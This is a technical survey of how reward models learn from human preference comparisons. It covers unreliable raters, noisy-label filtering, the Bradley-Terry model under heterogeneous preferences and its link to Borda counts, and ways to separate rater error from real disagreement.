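Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and that responses A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 80%, even though most of the raters chose B.

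Huang and colleagues train on the most probable label for each pair and drop pairs where this is a tie. They also give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. To do this, they weight each vote by the rater's reliability, compute the entropy H of the split (0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even one), and multiply the pair's loss by

½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. This multiplier is always between 0.5 and 1. However small λ is, an evenly split pair keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues use the weights to train a policy directly, but a developer could apply the same labels and weights to a reward model.

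Assuming one true label risks treating a minority's preferences as errors. Suppose that seven of ten raters always choose the brief response and three always choose the detailed one. The method estimates "brief" as the true label every time and models the other three raters as always recording the opposite. A vote for the detailed response from one of those three then counts as evidence for the brief one. Their reliability scores also drop far below the others', so the weighting treats a 7–3 split as much closer to unanimous than it is. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean the true label to force a single objectively correct answer, but the training treats it as one.

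Agreement between raters is also a poor measure of reliability when they make the same errors. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, two raters who judge by fluency agree 79% of the time, and two fact-checkers only 61%. Estimating reliability from agreement would therefore tend to make the fluency judges look more reliable.

Outside information about what raters know can help here. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well each rater's choices should match their true preferences, given what the rater knows. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models produced by existing methods.

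### Discarding suspect labels

Developers can also remove labels that look wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 38.97% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. The figure comes from Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier that did not train on that example predicts a different label with enough confidence.

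Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples because the classifier gave their labels a low probability, but many of those labels may be correct. HH-RLHF has only about 161,000 training pairs, so each sample seems to be a single response with a label for whether the rater preferred it. If so, the classifier had to predict the result of a comparison from only one of the two responses, and a good response that lost to an excellent one would look mislabeled.

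A classifier that saw both responses would still disagree with many honest labels. On pairs with a gap of 1, a classifier that always predicted the more common choice would disagree with 27% of labels, even if no rater made a mistake. It can also disagree with raters who consistently prefer something different from the majority. Using the same method, Pan and colleagues found only 3.6% noise in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback. Those datasets have scores for individual responses, which are easier to predict from the response alone.

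Pan and colleagues use this estimate to set up their own filter, SelectiveRM. It relies on optimal transport, a way of matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. Here the two collections are the recorded labels and the model's predictions:

1. Turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Set the cost of matching example i's label to the model's prediction for example j. The cost is the squared distance between their embeddings plus the loss from using that prediction for that label.
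3. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a fraction κ of the data, where κ is 1 minus Cleanlab's noise estimate.
4. Train the model on the matched examples, then repeat with its new predictions.

The filter tends to leave out a label that conflicts with the predictions for all similar examples, because such a label is hard to fit. This works if similar responses deserve similar scores. But two answers that differ only in whether they name Jacob Zuma or Cyril Ramaphosa as president may have very similar embeddings, so the filter could discard a correct label that penalises the wrong name.

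Pan and colleagues tested the filter by flipping 20% of the labels in three datasets. Compared with standard training, the filter reduced mean squared error on the original test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 for HelpSteer and from 0.089 to 0.057 for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They also trained policies with the resulting rewards and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge whether the policies' responses to harmful requests were safe. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

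The flips did not depend on what the responses said, so these tests don't show how well the filter handles errors that raters share. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail if systematic errors resemble real preferences. The safety score counts any refusal as safe and doesn't measure helpfulness.

Conversely, real preferences can resemble errors. If 30% of raters like long answers that the rest dislike, and Cleanlab flags the minority's labels, κ becomes 0.7 and the filter can drop all of those labels. The reward model would then learn a near-unanimous preference even though the raters were split 70–30.

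Gao and colleagues also found that filtering out low-confidence labels significantly improved policies for some kinds of error, while a stronger KL penalty and more dropout did not help.

Filtering can remove raters instead of labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms shifts mean harm ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale and reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but their analysis supports weaker claims. The 13.19 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

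To get the majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind the 18.6%, which could be 17 out of about 91 prompts or the combined 28 out of about 150.

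Their measure of inconsistency is the variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of that rater's scores on prompts drawn at random from all those they rated. It doesn't require raters to score any prompt twice. A rater who scores a security researcher's question differently from a stalker's gets a higher ratio than one who scores every privacy prompt about the same, even if the first rater would give exactly the same scores again.

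Raters with higher ratios also tended to rate prompts as less harmful (correlation −0.65). Some may have been careless, but others may have held a more permissive view or judged each case on its details. The filter would remove them all. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

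## What one reward represents when raters want different things

Suppose raters make no mistakes and their choices are recorded accurately, but they want different things from a response. Each rater has their own reward function and chooses between two responses with the Bradley-Terry probability given by the gap between their rewards for the two. A reward model fitted to all their choices still gives each response a single score.

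### The average of several curves

With anonymous binary labels, each choice comes from an unknown member of the population. As Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write it, the chance that the first response wins is the average of the raters' separate chances:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = E_u σ(r_u(x, y₁) − r_u(x, y₂))

Here r_u is the reward function of rater u, and E_u is the average over raters. Because the logistic function is curved, this is not the same as the logistic function of the average gap. Two groups of raters show the difference:

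| Raters | Share | Gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Whole population, on average | 100% | −0.5 | 51.7% |

Averaged across raters, B's reward is 0.5 higher than A's. If every rater had that same gap, A would win only 38% of comparisons. But A wins 51.7%, so the reward model scores A 0.07 higher than B.

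The minority's strong preference has little effect because each label counts as one choice. At a gap of 4, the minority already chooses B 98% of the time, and even an infinite gap would leave A with 51.2% of the wins. Strength of preference still has some influence, because the majority's preference is so mild that its members often choose B. A would win 70% of comparisons if everyone always chose their favourite, but the majority's choices of B nearly remove that lead.

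Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled rate by

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across raters, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example V is 5.25, and the formula gives 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%. The second term is positive when m is negative and negative when m is positive, so disagreement moves the pooled rate towards 50%. Here it moves the rate past 50%, which reverses the order. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, since it uses the same loss.

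Fitted rewards often still put responses in the right order, even when the gaps between them are wrong. If half the raters favour A over B by 1 and half by 3, the fitted gap is 1.67 instead of the average, 2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by average reward if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. Ordinary tastes can easily break this condition. For example, a rater who likes long answers departs from the average in the same direction on every long answer.

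### Why the average reward cannot be recovered

If every rater favoured A by 0.07, A would also win 51.7% of comparisons. Anonymous labels from that population would look exactly like labels from the 70–30 population, even though the average reward favours A in that population and B in the 70–30 one. A method that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the 51.7% win rate more precise.

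Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who always choose the response they prefer. In their example, half the raters value B 3 points more than A and the other half value it 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. If the first half instead value B 1 point more and the other half value it 3 points less, B is worse by 1 point on average. The raters split evenly in both cases, so their comparisons can't show which response is better on average.

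Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any number of responses and to any continuous curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. One of their proofs takes a population with some average reward and changes it in three steps:

1. Multiply every rater's rewards by a large number γ.
2. Keep only a fraction 1/γ of these raters.
3. Replace the rest with people who are indifferent between all responses.

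Suppose that everyone favours A over B by 1, so A wins 73% of comparisons. If instead only 1/γ of the raters favour A, each by γ, and the rest are indifferent, the average difference in reward is still 1, but the labels get closer to coin flips as γ grows. A wins 55% of comparisons when γ = 10 and 50.5% when γ = 100. If the raters had favoured B in the same way, the average would be −1 and A would win 49.5% at γ = 100, so telling the two populations apart takes more and more comparisons as γ grows. Any ranking of the responses can be hidden in this way, so no algorithm with a fixed number of comparisons can guarantee to beat guessing by a fixed margin.

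Those populations are extreme, and a developer might reasonably assume that no rater has a gap of 100. This proof would then no longer apply, but the problem in the 70–30 example would remain, because no gap there is larger than 4.

The average reward also depends on a convention for scaling each rater's rewards. Choices identify only the product of a rater's sharpness and their reward gap. The minority's gap of 4 may therefore mean that they choose four times as sharply as the majority, not that their preference is stronger. Averaging the gaps would then give them more weight for being consistent. Even complete records of every rater's choices would not settle whether they deserve the extra weight.

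### The fit counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters want different things, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's wins against all the others. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score.

This follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to each pair's reward gap, which is proportional to the difference between the observed and predicted win rates. At the lowest loss, the gradient for each response's reward is zero, so its predicted win rates against the other responses add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, and therefore a higher observed total.

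Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 5% rank them C, B, A. Each rater always chooses the response they rank higher. Each response's win rates against the other two add up to 1.20 for A (0.60 + 0.60), 1.35 for B (0.40 + 0.95) and 0.45 for C (0.40 + 0.05). If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.22 higher than A's, although 60% of raters prefer A to each of the other responses.

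Changing how often raters compare each pair can reverse this result:

| Pair | Raters' choices | Predicted if all pairs are equally common | Predicted if A–B is ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 44% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% | 75% |

In the last column, A's reward is about 0.32 higher than B's. The raters' preferences are the same in both fits, and the fits could differ this way even with unlimited data. Best-of-n would return B under the first fit and A under the second.

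The mix of pairs that raters compare depends on which responses developers sample. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of raters. One group's rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. When the first two responses are sampled equally often, the fitted reward model ranks the second above the first if the third makes up 2% of the samples, but reverses that order if the third makes up 4%.

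They also looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's reward for each answer option from the group's answers, then calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling rates. Some change in the sampling rates altered the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. These are reconstructed preferences over survey answers, so the 20% may not carry over to responses from a language model.

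Borda counts can rank options differently from average rewards even when majority votes agree with the averages. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters give option a a reward of 10 and the rest give it 0. Option b gets 3 from 90% of raters and 1 from the rest, and option c gets 2 from everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average. The fitted reward still ranks b first because b beats c more often than a does. The Borda count uses only the share of options that each rater ranks below a response, so it ignores the large margin by which 60% of raters prefer a.

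Raters can also gain by misreporting. In the worked example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. B's total would then fall to 0.75 and C's would rise to 1.05, leaving A first with 1.20. For this to work, A's supporters would need to know roughly how other people vote, and enough of them would have to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome.

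### The closest single reward

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain more generally why the mix of pairs matters. They start from the recorded data, without assuming that any true reward exists. Let P(x, y, y′) be the frequency of records in which y beat y′ on prompt x. For each pair that raters compared, the records give

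ω(y over y′, given x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

For each compared pair y and y′, we can calculate the share of comparisons that y won. The paper calls the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution. It describes the preferences in the data whether the labels came from one person, a divided crowd or an AI judge. It is undefined for pairs that nobody compared.

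The Bradley-Terry model can match these shares exactly if and only if each response has a positive strength h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every compared pair. For three responses, the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C must then equal the odds of A over C. In the worked example, the first two are 1.5 and 19, which multiply to 28.5, but the odds of A over C are only 1.5. No single reward can match all three.

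A developer can guarantee that the data fit the Bradley-Terry model by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently, for example from a strong language model and a weak one. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write the response. This reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model, including any quirks of style. Pukdee and colleagues warn that editing a rejected response to produce the preferred one breaks independence. The Bradley-Terry model may then not fit, although choices can follow it exactly even without independence.

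When no exact match exists, the fit finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

E KL(ω ‖ σ(reward gap))

Here the KL divergence measures how far the predicted choice probability for a pair is from the observed share. The average E weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Mathematicians call this kind of best approximation a projection.

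In the worked example, the divergences for the three pairs add up to 0.21 for the fit that puts B first and 0.26 for the fit that puts A first. If the A–B pair counts ten times, the totals become 0.64 and 0.26, so the fit that puts A first is closer. Both fits get some pairs badly wrong, and the weights determine how much each error adds to the total.

Pukdee and colleagues trained two reward models on synthetic comparisons of 16 items. They trained the first on choices that followed a Bradley-Terry model. For the second, they altered the choices so that no reward could match them, but kept the closest reward the same. Both models approached that reward as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original choices and from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the altered ones. Much of the remaining error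 with the altered choices comes from fitting them with a single reward, which more data cannot fix.

### Is the Borda ranking a fair compromise?

Ranking B first in the worked example is defensible because B is every rater's first or second choice, while 40% of raters rank A last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count has strong theoretical guarantees, including Pareto optimality, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. It also notes that a reward model linear in fixed features cannot implement the Borda count, so a restricted reward model may lack these guarantees.

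Critics object that a majority's favourite can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red has 7 pairwise wins and blue has 6, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. The paper proposes maximal lotteries instead, a voting rule that selects an option if it beats every other by majority and otherwise chooses at random with probabilities set by the rule.

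Other critics worry about minorities with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. Averaging rewards would protect these students, but it would give more influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which the same paper warns could be dangerous.

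Shirali and colleagues call a similar effect "mediocrity promotion". In their example, one third of raters strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win the Borda count, even though their average reward is 1 and the average for long or short ones is 1.33. Medium may still be the best choice for a developer who must choose one length for everyone, because either extreme would leave two thirds of raters with a reward of 0.

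*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the paradoxes mostly disappear in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. It proves that if exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt, a response that wins all its comparisons always gets the highest fitted reward. If the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward reproduces it.

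However, a single label counts as a "majority" in this theorem. If three randomly chosen raters each label a different pair in the worked example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its 38% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that the response most people prefer is ranked first.

The theorem also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. In a real reward model, shared weights pool labels from similar pairs on different prompts. If 60% of raters prefer brief answers, the model will learn roughly a 60–40 split from many single labels on different prompts. The reward can therefore again reflect the mixture of raters' preferences, even though no pair has two labels.

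Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority votes "largely incidental", because it depends on developers saving money on labels. For datasets with several labels per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair and fitting the reward model to the results. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. In the worked example, A has two such wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. But the vote turns a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split into identical labels, so the reward model cannot learn the difference.

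These papers mostly use constructed examples, which show what can happen but not how often. Shirali and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect. They relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model trained on the pooled labels still agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Direct preference optimisation agreed on only 67.4%, though some of that gap probably comes from the difficulty of training the policy.

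### Rewards for groups and individuals

Some researchers would track groups or individual raters instead of pooling everyone's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what pooling does when raters follow different instructions. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that the type of prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving harmful answers.

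A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model trained on both kinds of label. This rule suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a response. On matters of taste, it would favour responses that nobody strongly dislikes.

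Another proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which response scores highest under this method, even though it doesn't change any predicted choice. Taking the minimum of several reward models has the same weakness.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that uses only each group's reward for the response itself can avoid this problem only by taking a weighted average of those rewards. They favour weighting each person equally but call the choice a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Measuring every group's reward relative to a shared reference response would give the groups a common zero, but the result would then depend on which response was chosen as the reference.

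Records of who belongs to which group make the average reward recoverable. Suppose that one rater of every type labels each pair, with all types equally common. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of the raters' gaps)

In the example with 70% and 30% groups, ten raters would include seven with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −4. Their gaps add up to −5, which gives the correct average of −0.5. But all ten would agree on only about one attempt in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the best policy given unlimited data must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

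In a test with three simulated rater types, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. These labels came from resampling the simulated raters' choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with people.

They therefore suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards. This uses all the labels, but it takes more training and memory and requires developers to know each rater's type. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if raters are anonymous and may give only one comparison each, developers cannot sort them into groups and estimate each group's rewards. Even knowing that two labels came from the same person adds information that anonymous labels lack.

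A developer who has a separate reward for each group could also give each user responses that suit their group, instead of averaging the rewards. The developer could then avoid choosing one summary length for everyone, but would have to know which group each user belongs to. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

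## Telling rater error from real disagreement

Suppose many raters compare two responses and split evenly between them. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Everyone is unsure. Each rater leans towards one response on one occasion and towards the other on the next.
- Two camps firmly disagree. Half the raters always choose the first response and half always choose the second.
- Everyone sees a tie. The interface doesn't allow ties, so raters pick a response at random.

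A Bradley-Terry fit gives two responses equal rewards whether raters are all unsure, split into two equal camps, or all see a tie, but the developer needs to handle each case differently. If everyone is unsure, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out. If there are two camps, either response will displease half the users, so the developer could tailor responses to users or decide openly whose preference to follow. If everyone sees a tie, both responses may be acceptable or the prompt may be too vague to judge them, and the developer would need to ask raters which is true.

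### Three quantities behind a split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what labels can reveal about such a split. They score a judgement as +1 if the rater prefers the first response, −1 if the rater prefers the second, and 0 if the rater has no preference. Let m be one rater's average score over many fresh judgements of the same pair, and let a be the share of those judgements in which the rater has no preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

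- The aggregate preference μ is the average of m across raters.
- The persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m across raters.
- The non-binary mass α is the average of a. It covers ties, refusals to judge and pairs that the rater finds incomparable.

If raters with no preference flip a fair coin when the interface forces a choice, the first response wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the comparisons. Anonymous binary labels therefore determine μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that they determine nothing else, because τ and α can take any values that satisfy

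0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, if the first response wins 70% of comparisons, μ is 0.4. The non-binary mass could be anything from 0 to 0.6. Even if nobody sees a tie, persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84. It is 0 if every rater chooses the first response with probability 70%, and 0.84 if 70% of raters always choose the first response and the other 30% always choose the second. Mixing these two populations gives every value in between.

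If two populations have the same μ, any test that uses only anonymous binary labels, however many, will misidentify at least one of them half the time or more. The next table shows which extra data would separate the three even splits:

| Situation | μ | τ | α | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
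| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer who wants to measure camps, doubt and ties separately needs to ask the same raters twice and give them the option to abstain. Asking twice reveals the camps but can't separate doubt from ties, so the option to abstain is needed to reveal the ties. That option isn't enough by itself because it can't separate doubt from camps.

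Comparisons with other responses could also offer clues, since a mixture of camps can produce win rates that no single set of Bradley-Terry rewards matches. But a developer who uses them has to assume that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. Saravanan and colleagues' result makes no assumption about how choices depend on rewards.

### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose a rater makes two forced choices on the same pair, and the choices are independent apart from the rater's lasting tendency m. If we score each choice as +1 or −1, the product of the two scores averages m² for that rater. Across raters, the average of m² is μ² + τ. For two different raters, the average product is only μ². Two choices disagree when their product is −1, so the chance of disagreement is half of 1 minus the average product. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

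τ = 2 × (rate at which two raters disagree − rate at which one rater gives different answers)

Suppose two raters disagree about a question 40% of the time, and one rater asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. The variance of a single label is twice the disagreement rate between raters, or 0.80. Persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 0.40, so half of the variance comes from lasting differences between raters and half from changes within each rater.

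These rates don't reveal how large the minority is. Here are two populations that both produce 40% and 20%:

- 79% of raters choose the first response 89% of the time, and the other 21% choose it 11% of the time.
- 52% of raters always choose the first response, 8% always choose the second, and 40% choose at random.

Asking each rater three or more times would help to tell these apart.

The formula also holds for averages over many questions, as long as both disagreement rates cover the same mix. A developer could sample 1,000 pairs and collect three labels on each, two from one rater and one from another. In the example, this would estimate the average τ with a standard error of about 0.04.

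Measuring τ for one question takes far more data. To be 95% sure of placing τ and α on the right side of a threshold when each is 0.1 away from it, the guarantee in Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeated judgements, 61,000 anonymous labels and 960 judgements with an abstain option. The bound is conservative, but no developer will collect anything close to that for a single pair. In practice, repeated judgements can measure lasting disagreement across poetry prompts, for example, but not on one poem.

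Squaring the observed average also biases the estimate when there are few labels per question. The paper's basic formula underestimates τ by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of anonymous labels per question. With five labels per question in the example, the formula would give 0.24 on average instead of 0.40. The paper includes a correction, and comparing the two disagreement rates directly avoids the bias.

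### When the assumptions fail

Raters may remember their first answer and repeat it. If they did this on half of the second judgements in the example, they would give different answers only 10% of the time, and τ would appear to be 0.60. If they always did it, all disagreement would look persistent. Fatigue or stress that lasts through both judgements has the same effect, so the second judgement should come on a different day.

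Two studies have asked people to judge responses twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Every second score was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Preferences may be less stable than judgements of similarity. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response again in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called it slightly better. The remaining cases may not all be reversals, because people could also answer "about the same", but they evidently weren't just repeating answers they remembered.

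Raters who have no preference but must choose may also favor one position. If they choose the first response with probability λ, the average label is μ + (2λ − 1)α, where α is the share of judgements that are ties and μ is the share that prefer the first response minus the share that prefer the second. Suppose half of all judgements are ties, the rest split evenly, and λ is 80%. The first response then wins 65% of comparisons, even though μ is zero. If λ is unknown, anonymous labels no longer determine even μ. An abstain option solves this, because μ can then be calculated from the choices of raters who don't abstain, as a share of all raters.

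*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read responses before choosing, found no bias towards the first or second response (p = 0.593). That test covers only the average effect of position. Suppose all raters see a tie, but half always break ties by choosing the longer response and half by choosing the shorter. If they had to choose again, they would make the same choices, giving τ = 1, just as if two groups had strong opposing preferences. Letting raters abstain would expose these habits, but swapping the responses' positions would not.

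Tired raters may press the tie button to save effort, and unsure raters may press it instead of guessing, which makes it harder to tell doubt from a true tie.

Disagreement can also persist because some raters keep making the same mistake. In the earlier example of the fluent wrong answer, half the raters checked the facts and half could not. Two of these raters disagree 48.9% of the time, and the same rater, asked twice, gives different answers 30.2% of the time, so τ is 0.37. The raters misled by the fluent answer would mostly choose it again. Saravanan and colleagues therefore do not claim that τ measures differences in values, since it could equally come from raters who understood the task differently.

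The experiments simulate raters with the same formulas as the proofs, so they do not test any of these assumptions. The main experiment used 360 questions, of which a third called for averaging, a third for tailoring responses and a third for asking raters more questions. Win rates were the same in all three groups, and anonymous labels distinguished the groups no better than chance. Repeats and abstentions together identified all three reliably.

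### What a choice among three adds

A developer who finds persistent disagreement may also want to know what the different raters prefer. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study when a developer can learn this from data that don't record who the raters are. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as its length, with weights that differ between raters. Each rater makes a single choice.

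Binary choices cannot reveal the distribution of these weights, even with unlimited raters. The proof uses a population in which half the raters have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite. If one half chooses a response with probability 88%, the other half chooses it with probability 12%, so its average win rate is 50%. The average is 50% for every possible pair, whether the weights are small, large or zero. The same cancellation can hide two opposed groups of equal size within a larger population.

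A choice of the best of three responses can expose them. Suppose raters see a short, a medium and a long response, and each step up in length adds 2 to the reward for half the raters and subtracts 2 for the other half. A second population doesn't care about length:

| Population | Any pair | Short is best of three | Medium is best of three | Long is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half want long, half want short | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
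| Nobody cares about length | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few raters in the divided population choose the medium response, because it is nobody's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 economics paper by Jeremy Fox and co-authors, who prove that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights under certain conditions. The features must vary enough to be distinguished from one another, what raters see must not depend on their preferences, and very extreme weights must be rare enough. Raters must also choose according to the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry model. Repeats and abstentions reveal τ and α without such an assumption.

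Binary choices can reveal a rater's weights if the same rater makes enough of them. The comparisons must vary in at least as many independent ways as there are features, and the developer needs more than one label per comparison to estimate the rater's choice probability. For a scalar head with 4,096 weights, that means thousands of comparisons per rater.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices with simulated raters who chose among short descriptions of personality. Two types of rater, each 30% of the population, had opposite preferences, and a third type made up the remaining 40%. Each rater made one choice. The researchers' algorithm estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, trains a policy for each type with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. The table gives the policies' accuracy in predicting each type's choices:

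| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types inferred from two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed types, but knowing the true types helped far more. Part of the gain from three-way choices may simply reflect the extra information in each one, since picking the best of three implies two comparisons.

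### Why raters disagree in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several raters per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, raters divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

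Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
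| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but it records the researchers' own reading of the pairs. No rater judged a pair twice, so we can't tell whether a rater who chose the longer response would have chosen it again a day later. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences also removed many of the cases where raters were probably least sure. The last row covers factual or other errors that some raters missed or minded less than others did, so at least some of those disagreements are rater error.

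Standard reward models did not reflect the divisions among raters. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap in reward between the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed, 0.86 on pairs they mostly called ties, and 1.22 on divided pairs. Where raters had strong preferences in both directions, it was 1.34. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to favour one side almost as strongly as if everyone agreed.

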